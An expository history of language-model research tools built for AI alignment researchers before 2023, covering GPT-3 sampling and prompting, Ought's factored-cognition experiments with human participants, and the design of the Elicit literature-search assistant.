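# Language-model tools for alignment researchers built before 2023

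## What the tool builders had to work with

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than today's. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, a few small groups built tools for alignment researchers using language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore also write text. A group called Ought moved from experiments on human reasoning to building Elicit, a research assistant. Other builders made Loom, an interface for exploring many machine-written continuations of a text, as well as a machine-readable collection of alignment writing and services for searching it and answering questions about it. What these tools could do depended largely on the state of the alignment literature and on the language models that companies, above all OpenAI, let outsiders use, neither of which the builders controlled.

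### A young field with scattered results

Alignment researchers had few settled publishing habits. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writings up to mid-2022 and described a fast-growing literature scattered across preprints, blogs, a newsletter of article summaries, recorded talks, notes shared among colleagues, and posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated online forum dating from 2018. Some exchanges took place only by instant message. Researchers used these channels because they were quick, but newcomers had trouble finding their way through them, and the field had no agreed division into subfields to guide them.

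Theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to preprint servers, so a student who searched only the preprints would have missed much of the theory. Kirchner and colleagues had a reason to stress the disorder, because they hoped to build research tools on their collection, but the number of places they had to search shows that the research was scattered.

### How a language model produces text

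A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that frequent words take fewer tokens than rare ones. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text added this way is called the completion. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) point out in *Multiversal views on language models* that, because of this random step, running the same prompt several times yields completions that diverge.

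Suppose the prompt is "The researcher opened the" and only three words can follow: "paper" with probability 0.6, "door" with 0.3 and "window" with 0.1. Two runs pick the same word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they differ at the first word 54% of the time. If the chance of a match were the same at every later word, only about 2% of pairs would still agree after five words.

Users control the randomness with a setting called temperature, or T. The model first produces raw scores, and the program divides them by T before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the example become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the same steps flatten the distribution (figures rounded):

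| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paper" | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| "door" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "window" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Chance that two runs pick the same word | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2, an earlier and smaller OpenAI model, produced repetitive text when the program always looked for the most probable continuation. In one case, a news story about unicorns ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing from the full list of probabilities produced text that wandered off topic. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that the program sooner or later picks a bad one, and the text that follows goes astray. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as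 it takes for their probabilities to add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "paper" and "door" would stay in the example, with their probabilities rescaled to two thirds and one third, and "window" would drop out.

Holtzman and colleagues also cite evidence that lowering the temperature improves the quality of the text but reduces its variety. Someone using a research tool to summarize a paper would therefore set the temperature low, while someone looking for ideas has reason to raise it, generate a dozen completions and discard most of them.

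### Prompts, fine-tuning and instructions

GPT-3 shaped many of the tools. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. It was trained to predict the next token over some 300 billion tokens of text, more than four fifths of it from the web. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of its API, which let outside programs send a prompt to the company's computers and receive a completion. OpenAI kept the model private, decided who could use it and said it would cut off harmful uses, so anyone who built on GPT-3 depended on access that the company could withdraw.

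GPT-3 in this form was a base model, meaning that it was trained only to continue text. Users therefore had to write a text whose natural continuation was the output they wanted. For example, a prompt might contain three abstracts, each followed by a one-sentence summary, and then a fourth abstract, which the model would probably continue with a summary. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot prompting. They call it one-shot when the prompt has a single example and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. Examples helped more on some tasks than on others. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, its score rose only from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many.

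Adding examples to a prompt could also lower accuracy. When asked to predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model needs several examples to pick up the pattern. Users could not easily have predicted this, and finding a good prompt was partly trial and error.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The desired behaviour then no longer has to be spelled out in every prompt. But someone has to assemble the training texts, typically thousands or more for a single task, and the model may learn accidental features of a narrow collection. From the start, OpenAI's API let customers fine-tune models on their own examples.

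Base models handled plain requests badly. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with requests to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction of web text, since such a request could easily appear in a list of similar ones.

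*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage method for fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for outputs that the second model predicted people would prefer, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters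 to those of the full-size GPT-3.

Those figures measure the preferences of hired raters on prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half of the prompts asked for free writing and only 4.2% for summaries, so the study is weak evidence about help with research. Its figures on invented facts are more relevant. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but inventing something in one answer out of five is still a poor record for a program that reports what papers found.

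The InstructGPT models became the default on the API on 27 January 2022, after more than a year in beta, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The extra training took less than 2% of the computing and data used in the original training, and OpenAI thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. Builders who started in 2020 had to draw out those abilities themselves.

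### How much GPT-3 could take in

GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it could process at once. The window had to hold the instructions, any examples, the material and the completion, because the model adds each token it generates to its input before generating the next.

Research papers are much longer than GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*, compiled about 215,000 preprints and counted an average of 4,938 words in each, after removing figures, tables and everything past the conclusion. *Document-Level Abstractive Summarization* (2022) gives an average of 5,467 words, or 10,079 tokens, for the same collection. Its tokenizer differs from GPT-3's, so the comparison is rough, but by these figures GPT-3 could hold about a fifth of an average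 paper. In practice it could hold less, because the completion had to fit in the same window. A completion as long as the collection's average abstract, 438 tokens, would leave 1,610 tokens for the paper, or 16% of it.

One way around the limit was to split up the text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise a book section by section, then summarise the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. An average paper would make seven pieces of up to 1,610 tokens each. Seven abstract-length summaries come to more than 3,000 tokens, which again exceeds the context window, so the builder has to ask for shorter summaries or add another round of summarising.

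Each layer can lose information. The book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context. Novels of several hundred thousand words are harder to summarize than papers, though omitting an assumption from a proof can do more damage than omitting a scene from a novel. Wu and colleagues left open how far ordinary tasks can be divided up in this way, which Ought had been testing with human participants. The GPT-3-era limits described here are out of date. Context windows, for example, have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*.

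### Searching by meaning

Another way to work within a short context window is to put only the few passages that matter into the prompt. Keyword search is bad at finding them when writers use different words for the same thing, as easily happens in a young field. Semantic search instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, used a model called SPECTER to turn each article's title and abstract into 768 numbers.

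Embeddings of two numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose the question "How do AI systems cheat on their reward?" has the embedding (4, 3), a forum post on "specification gaming", a technical term for much the same thing, has (12, 5), and a notice offering a reward for a lost dog has (−3, 4). The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings, adds the products, and divides the sum by the length of each embedding. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, which is 5 for the question, 13 for the post and 5 for the notice.

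- Question and post: (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97.
- Question and notice: (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, 0 that they are at a right angle, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The post scores clearly higher than the notice, although only the notice shares the word "reward" with the question. Straight-line distance would have wrongly ranked the notice first, since it lies 7.1 units from the question and the post lies 8.2.

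A search tool computes the embeddings of all its documents once and stores them. When a user asks a question, the tool computes the question's embedding, scores every document against it and returns the documents with the highest scores. Because the scores reflect subject rather than accuracy, a mistaken post and its refutation may both rank near the top. An embedding of a paper's title and abstract will also miss any point that appears only in the body.

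### Augmentation and automation

The same components can be used for augmentation, which makes a human researcher more productive, or automation, in which the AI system does the research itself. In a search for earlier work on reward cheating, for example, an augmentation tool might return ten ranked papers for a person to read and judge before deciding what to ask next. An automated system would also read and judge the papers, choose the next question and continue until it had a finding. The difference is one of degree, since a researcher who accepts a machine-written summary without opening the paper already relies on the program for some of the judgement.

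Reynolds and McDonell argued for augmentation in creative writing, where they wanted interfaces that leave writers feeling "freed rather than replaced". With GPT-3, augmentation was nearly the only option for research too. The model could take in only a fifth of a paper at once and often invented facts, so a person had to choose its material and check its output. The AI research agents of 2026 are much closer to automation. One can check an automated system's findings directly, but testing whether an augmentation tool works requires comparing what researchers achieve with and without it. That comparison takes researchers' time, which is scarce in a small field.

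## 2018 to 2020: Ought tests whether people can split up reasoning

Ought was a small non-profit in San Francisco, co-founded and led by Andreas Stuhlmüller. It wanted to make AI as useful for open-ended questions, such as which climate policies would work or which career to choose, as it already was for tasks with a clear score. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), developers knew how to apply AI only where a metric or quick feedback showed whether an answer was good. Nobody can score a climate policy that way, and a person who cannot judge an answer may reward one that only sounds right.

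Ought (2018) reported in a progress update that by July 2018 it had tax-exempt status, a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project and two prototype programs. It had not yet tested its main idea with more than one person at a time.

### Why Ought began with people

The main idea was factored cognition, which means solving a hard question by splitting it into small questions, each answerable with little context. Stuhlmüller later stressed that the term refers to the research question of whether and how such splitting can work, and is not an approach to alignment by itself. It mattered for alignment because of iterated amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. The proposal starts with a worker, either a person or a model that imitates a person over short stretches of work. In the amplification step, the worker hands sub-questions to copies of itself, so the group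 can answer harder questions than one worker could. In the distillation step, developers train a single fast model to give the answers the group would give. That model becomes the worker in the next round.

Without distillation, the trees of workers would soon become too large. If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree with ten levels below the first question requires 2,047 workers, and one with twenty levels requires more than two million.

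The hope was that such a system would stay trustworthy as it grew more capable, because it would learn from short steps that a person could read and approve. A reader who commented on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans's write-up of one of Ought's experiments, gave another, practical reason to keep the steps short. Developers can collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few that span ten years.

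This approach depends on small pieces of work adding up to good answers, and Ought could test that before suitable AI existed. Ought thought machine learning in 2019 was not advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, so it had people do the work and planned for software to gradually take over their roles.

### A small tree worked through

One of the questions Ought collected in 2019 was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. Ought split the question into finding the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then dividing the first by the second. The tree below adds one more level and uses made-up measurements.

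| Worker | Question on the worker's screen | What the worker does | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*? | Asks B for the frog's volume and C for a cell's volume, then divides | 96 / 0.000001 = 96 million |
| B | What is the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* in cubic millimetres? | Asks D for measurements, then multiplies | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 |
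| C | What is the volume of a cell in this frog in cubic millimetres? | Treats the cell as a cube 0.01 mm wide | 0.01³ = 0.000001 |
| D | How long, wide and high is an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*? | Looks it up | 8, 4 and 3 mm |

A's question is the root question. Questions go down the tree and answers come back up. D never learns that anyone is counting cells, and A never sees the frog's measurements.

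Suppose that C takes the cell to be 0.02 mm wide instead. The cell's volume comes out eight times as large, and A reports 12 million cells. A has no reason to suspect a mistake, since 12 million looks as plausible as 96 million. But someone who checks only C's work can find the mistake without knowing the rest of the tree. A bad split is harder to repair. When A divides one volume by the other, A assumes that the frog consists only of cells, and B, C and D cannot correct that assumption however careful they are.

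### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Ought's first multi-person test of the idea was Relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on a problem one after another instead of in a tree. Each had ten minutes, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. One of its simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

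Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The researchers estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, including time reading each other's notes, so many problems got no more time than one person might have needed. The low number of solutions is therefore weak evidence against splitting up work.

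In the longest chain, forty-one players worked for ten minutes each, almost seven hours in total, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and failed to solve it. A one-line bug in the code survived to the last player. Goldhaber and Evans think the bug probably contributed to the failure, because players could hardly find it in ten minutes in a program of that size. Other chains went better. Players solved one problem, Prize Strings, in three quick turns, and on another their answer was off by only 0.00000001.

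A participant who commented on the write-up sometimes needed their full ten-minute turn just to read the problem and what others had tried. They made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This suggests that short turns can work once someone has found a good way to split the problem, and that finding it is the difficult part.

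Goldhaber and Evans first say that Relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but later say only that it probably was, because they made no rigorous comparison. Ought (2018) noted in its December update that some participants could not have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber thought the results showed little about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. Another important difference from factored cognition was that every Relay player could see the whole problem.

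### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought tested trees of questions with a web application called Mosaic, which showed each participant one question at a time and let them answer it or ask sub-questions. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, generally with 90 seconds for each node of the tree.

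Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when participants split up the reasoning, and most were unfinished when the hour ended. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with some more practice and more time per question. It judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far, but added that the sessions had probably not reached the hard part.

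The sessions changed how Ought ran its experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on how many characters a participant could read and write. It also added "oracles", participants with full background information who directly answered the sub-questions Ought expected to learn least from. This saved time, but a finished tree was no longer evidence that people with little context could do all of the work.

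### From answering questions to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of judging answers, which it called factored evaluation. For many tasks, such as Sudoku, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Judging also suited AI training better, because if people can reliably pick the better of two answers, developers can reward a system for giving it without anyone having to demonstrate how to produce it.

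In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had access to all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a wrong but plausible one, and the judge could ask up to six questions to work out which was honest. The experts could mislead the judge, but they could not misquote the review. Each question also received an honest and a misleading answer, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. A line of questioning ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything further.

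If every judge asks six questions, three levels require 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. Ought's trees grew unmanageably large. In an extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the judge at the top still had not chosen an answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree and conceded the rest.

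Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win. But many of the strategies players tried worked only under this game's rules or only for music reviews, so Ought decided to develop strategies itself. By October 2019, it had not yet shown that its judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

The next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), kept each tree small by fixing its shape in advance. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that could be true or false, but the employee had to be at least 90% sure which. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then used sub-claims and supporting quotes to build the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second person who had read the review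 picked quotes that undermined each step.

The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw a single sub-claim with quotes for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. For comparison, Ought showed judges either the main claim alone or the main claim with up to 200 characters of quotes on each side and no sub-claims. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

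At least four people judged every step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if the estimates for a step are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a threshold of 23%. A claim counted as true only if every step in its argument passed. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each version it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

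| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, sub-claims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51% correct verdicts, so the arguments did help. But Ought picked the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, which inflates the figures. Two other settings that Ought reports for the version with sub-claims gave 59% and 55% correct verdicts. The 69% came from a setting that used the 1st percentile. With seven or eight judgments per step, that is close to the lowest estimate, so a single sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even false claims.

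The most important comparison is between the last two columns, because factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones. Ought could not show a significant difference between them, even though some judges in the version with sub-claims had more text to read. Ought also listed other flaws in the experiment. The people who wrote the claims also wrote the arguments, worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited this kind of tree. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and many participants judged several steps of the same argument.

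### Thinking that may not come apart

The main objection to factored cognition is that some thinking may require one person to hold a great deal in mind at once. The film reviews supplied small examples. One false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but a 200-character quote could hardly convey that. True claims could also be hard to support with short quotes, because a paragraph can make it clear that the reviewer liked a film even though no single sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to help, but it acknowledged that some of these errors seemed to come from fundamental limitations of small trees.

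The objection is stronger for research. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved many easier exercises and built up concepts that are hard to put into words. It is unclear how a crowd of people who have not read the book could replace that preparation in fifteen minutes each. It is also hard to split up the thinking of someone who gives up on a puzzle in the evening and sees the solution the next morning, since there are no written steps to hand on. Critics do not need to show that such thinking can never be split up. As the reader who commented on Relay pointed out, a system built from small steps has to compete with AI built in other ways, and if it is much less capable, developers will have strong incentives to build the other kind.

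Ought planned to use textbook exercises and puzzles of this sort as tests. In the meantime, it had some answers to the objection, including a theoretical one. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program called Affable to implement the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. According to Ought, once a person had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate all others by itself. A tree of small questions can therefore carry out any procedure that someone can spell out. This does not show that workers with little context can discover the right procedure, which is what the objection is about.

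Ought could accept enormous trees of subquestions in principle, because it expected a trained model to reproduce their answers without anyone running the trees in full. This would help only if such training, called distillation, works on trees that large, and the experiments with people did not test it.

Stuhlmüller later conceded part of the objection, saying there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the examples from an early talk. The talk had shown fairly simple splits, such as numerical estimates. Problems far beyond a human overseer would require general methods of learning and reasoning with concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right.

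Jungwon Byun (jungofthewon online), Ought's chief operating officer, thought that people could go on trading real-world examples for and against factorization forever. Byun was more interested in how the field could learn from research results, for instance through something like preregistration, in which researchers state their plans before they collect data. Preregistration would have improved the film-review experiment. But companies and research teams have long experience of dividing up mental work, and it seems wasteful to ignore that experience and rely on a few small experiments. The comparison is imperfect because team members usually know what the whole project is for, and workers in one of Ought's trees did not.

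The question was still open years later. By then, other researchers had reported negative results for debate, a related method in which two sides argue for different answers in front of a judge. Stuhlmüller wondered how much those results were due to judges having so little context, and how much to incidental choices about how people interacted with the models.

### Why the experiments ended

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* came out in January 2020 and discussed future experiments with deeper trees and longer texts, but Ought reported no further experiments of this kind. The next entries in Ought's *Updates* cover a fundraising round, a move into forecasting and then Elicit, its research assistant. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a short announcement of the January results, found the experiments not very conclusive and asked what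 had happened to the planned follow-ups and what that implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition.

Ought gave its reasons in an online question-and-answer session in August 2022. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method or carrying it out properly. The team could have studied essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good way to decide between them. When an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether the method did not work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Their findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and were unlikely to carry over to real use. Building a product made choosing a task easier, because they could concentrate on tasks that people wanted done.

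Splitting up reasoning among people also took a lot of work. In the film-review experiment, the version with sub-claims took about 32 judgments to reach a verdict on one claim about a one-page text, and a research question would need far more.

Language models could have been cheaper than human workers, but in 2019 they were not good enough. Ought fine-tuned GPT-2 to split up estimation questions like the one about the frog, and the model's steps matched those of people 15% of the time. A second system built on GPT-2 split up factual questions, looked up the parts on Google and got about 30% of the final answers right. An earlier project to predict people's careful judgments from their quick ones had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for what Ought called "relatively little scientific gain".

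GPT-3 appeared a few months after the film-review results. Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as the natural continuation of the experiments with people, since language models could now do the work participants had done. He and his colleagues had a product to explain by then, but their accounts fit what Ought wrote before it had one. In October 2019, Ought was already complaining about the size of its trees and planning to automate the work people did in them.

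## 2020 to 2022: Elicit moves from forecasting to literature search

Elicit began in 2020 as a website for recording and sharing probability forecasts, and its users did nearly all of the thinking themselves. That October, Ought (2020) described its plans for the site in *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. The post was about judgmental forecasting, which relies on people's intuitions and beliefs, unlike statistical forecasting, which extends trends in data. People have to use judgment when an event is rare or depends on someone else's decision. One of Ought's examples was a forecast of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn Roe v. Wade if President Trump nominated another justice.

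Ought chose forecasting partly because many decisions depend on it. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, has to forecast its earnings with and without the ads. Long-range forecasts also lack quick feedback, as do the other open-ended questions that interested Ought. A model that only imitates human forecasters will probably not become much better than they are, and Ought expected that surpassing them by much would require methods such as factored cognition, which it still described as unproven.

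### Writing down a forecast

Users entered ranges of possible outcomes, called bins, and gave each a probability. The bins could overlap, and their probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. Elicit drew the resulting curve and worked out other probabilities that the entries implied. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving before 2035, a 60% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 15% chance of not arriving before 2100. These numbers imply a 30% chance of arrival from 2035 to 2050 and a 25% chance from 2050 to 2100. If 25% looks wrong, the user can change the bins.

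Users could also attach notes to a range and view every earlier version of a forecast. Once the outcome was known, they could check whether they had missed a consideration or given it too much weight.

Much of Elicit's early use was on LessWrong, the discussion site linked to the Alignment Forum. In a thread from the summer of 2020, 14 people posted probability curves made in Elicit for when human-level AI would arrive. A mixture of the curves, weighted by readers' votes, had its midpoint in June 2047. The participants meant different things by "human-level", so the date means little, but the curves made it easier to see where people disagreed. Two participants revised their forecasts in the comments.

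*Delegate a forecast*, a thread from the same summer, invited people to give their questions to a forecaster. Someone asked in what year OpenAI's API would reach $100 million in total revenue, assuming it ever did. The forecaster split this into smaller questions, such as whether OpenAI would commercialize the API at all (94%) and when. Ought wanted software to eventually suggest such splits by itself.

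In November 2020 Ought and LessWrong let writers embed forecasts in posts. Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong* explains that a writer typed a yes-or-no question on Elicit's site and pasted the link into a post, where readers could add their own probabilities and see everyone else's. Ought hoped this would make readers stop to consider whether they agreed and push writers to state claims precisely. It also wanted to learn how people think about the future so it could automate more of the work.

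By December 2021, Ought was working on something else. A reader who praised the feature that month found that the page for creating questions was down. They could not recall any follow-up posts and thought the feature had needed dozens more examples and a feed of recent predictions.

### GPT-3 as a forecaster's assistant

The October post had already listed uses for language models. They could turn a vague worry into a question with a definite answer, or look up how often similar events had happened. Ought called this research the most time-consuming part of forecasting. A model might also translate a remark like "Most likely above 50" into a probability curve for the user to accept or reject.

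The first GPT-3 features reached testers two months later. Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, published on 16 December 2020, describes a tool built around "actions", small tasks that users defined by giving a few examples, without writing code. Elicit used the examples as a few-shot prompt and could apply the action to thousands of publications or datasets. The existing actions found think-tank publications, datasets and forecasting questions, or split a vague query into more concrete ones.

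Ought asked LessWrong readers to contribute more actions, such as one that suggests reasons for and against a claim and one that looks for the simplest explanation. It wanted good reasoners to write down their habits as reusable steps. The actions were still meant for forecasters, but most of them helped find and sort information.

### Why Ought turned to papers

Ought had also built Ergo, a software library for combining forecasts from models with forecasts from people. When a user asked in August 2022 why Ought had abandoned it, Ought answered that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research and reasoning behind them, not the forecasting software. It had therefore decided to work on the research.

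Ought also asked the people who signed up what they needed. According to Ought's *Elicit*, a plan from spring 2022, about 30% of the researchers who joined before the change said they most wanted help with literature review, far more than named any other need. This is good evidence of demand among people already interested in an AI research assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant would meet the need.

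The move to literature search also served Ought's longer-term aims. Researchers care about how someone reached a conclusion, and medicine and social science have explicit procedures for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Ought could copy these procedures step by step and compare its results with those of human reviewers. This suited its preference for process supervision, which means supervising a system's steps instead of only its results. Ought also thought the gap between experts and novices might teach it how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

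In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller quote a complaint about literature search by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider. He tracked his working time in 1957 and found that he spent 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

Ought had spent about seven months on the literature tool by spring 2022, so the work must have begun around late summer 2021. In March 2022, Ought (2022) said in *Building Elicit, the AI research assistant* that it was starting by "automating literature reviews". Automation was the long-term goal, however. The next month, Ought (2022) told users in *How to use Elicit responsibly* that Elicit helps with literature reviews but does not automate them, and that "You are the researcher and the expert, not Elicit."

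### One question goes through Elicit

The guide describes how the system worked on 25 April 2022. Byun and Stuhlmüller's example question, "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?", can serve to follow it. (Creatine is a food supplement popular with athletes.)

To find papers, Elicit dropped common words such as "the" and "and" from the user's query, which would leave something like "impact creatine cognition". It sent these keywords to Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, and got back the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results. Users could narrow the search by date, keyword or type of study.

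Elicit first used Babbage, the second smallest of the four GPT-3 models OpenAI offered, to rank papers by how relevant their titles and abstracts were to the question. It then made a second ranking with a fine-tuned version of T5, a language model from Google, and passed the top eight papers to the next step.

For each of the eight papers, a fine-tuned Davinci model wrote one sentence on what the abstract implied about the question. Ought had trained it on roughly 2,000 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a takeaway. Ought first called the column with these sentences "Answer to your question", then renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong and did not show where the answer came from.

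**Details.** Users could add further columns to the table, and different models filled them in. Suppose that one abstract reports a trial in which 60 adults took either 5 grams of creatine or a placebo every day for six weeks, and that the creatine group remembered more words from a list. Its row might look like this:

| Column | Entry for the invented trial | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaway from abstract | Creatine improved adults' memory for words | Davinci, fine-tuned |
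| Number of participants | 60 | Davinci Instruct, with a written prompt |
| Intervention | Creatine supplement | Curie, fine-tuned |
| Dose | 5 grams a day | Curie, fine-tuned |
| Randomized controlled trial | Yes | A simple classifier that looks only at which words occur |

The prompt for finding the number of participants instructed the model to rely only on the extract, to answer in one phrase or sentence, and to say that the paper did not mention the number if it really could not tell. For a question such as "Does creatine improve cognition?", another fine-tuned Davinci model added a column with each paper's likely answer, yes or no.

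When a user opened a paper, Elicit looked through the papers that cited it and showed the ones most likely to criticize its methods. Users could also star papers they liked and ask for more. Elicit then collected papers that cited the starred ones or were cited by them, instead of searching by keyword. Many researchers follow citations this way by hand.

The largest models took more than a second per query, so generating eight takeaways one after another would have taken at least eight seconds. Ought built software that identified which tasks were independent, ran those in parallel, and displayed each result as soon as it was ready.

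This arrangement was a form of factored cognition, with about ten kinds of subtask. But Ought's engineers had chosen the subtasks in advance, and they were the same for every question. Finding a good way to split a question had been the hard part of Ought's experiments with people, and Elicit did not do this in 2022. Ought planned to have later versions split questions themselves. For "How does caffeine affect longevity?", for example, Elicit would propose a search, a cut-off date and a minimum sample size, all of which the researcher could adjust.

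### Where papers could get lost

Ought advertised in its plan that Elicit could find relevant papers that shared no keywords with the question, and Byun and Stuhlmüller made a similar claim. In the April 2022 system, this could only be true of the ranking step, because the language models ranked only the first 1,000 results from Semantic Scholar's keyword search. If a question's keywords were "impact", "creatine" and "cognition", a paper called "Phosphocreatine supplements and memory" would contain none of them, and if the search left it out of those results, the models could not rank it. Ought knew about the problem and was building a semantic search engine for 200 million abstracts and 66 million full papers to replace the keyword search.

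Elicit used only abstracts, which fit in GPT-3's short context window, so it could not report a dose or a side effect that appeared only in the body of a paper. Ought planned to add the full text of open-access papers soon.

Elicit's database also had gaps. In the August 2022 session, a user who had tried a few queries in fields they knew said that Elicit missed studies they expected it to find. Ought replied that Elicit searched Semantic Scholar's collection and that the team was working on adding other sources.

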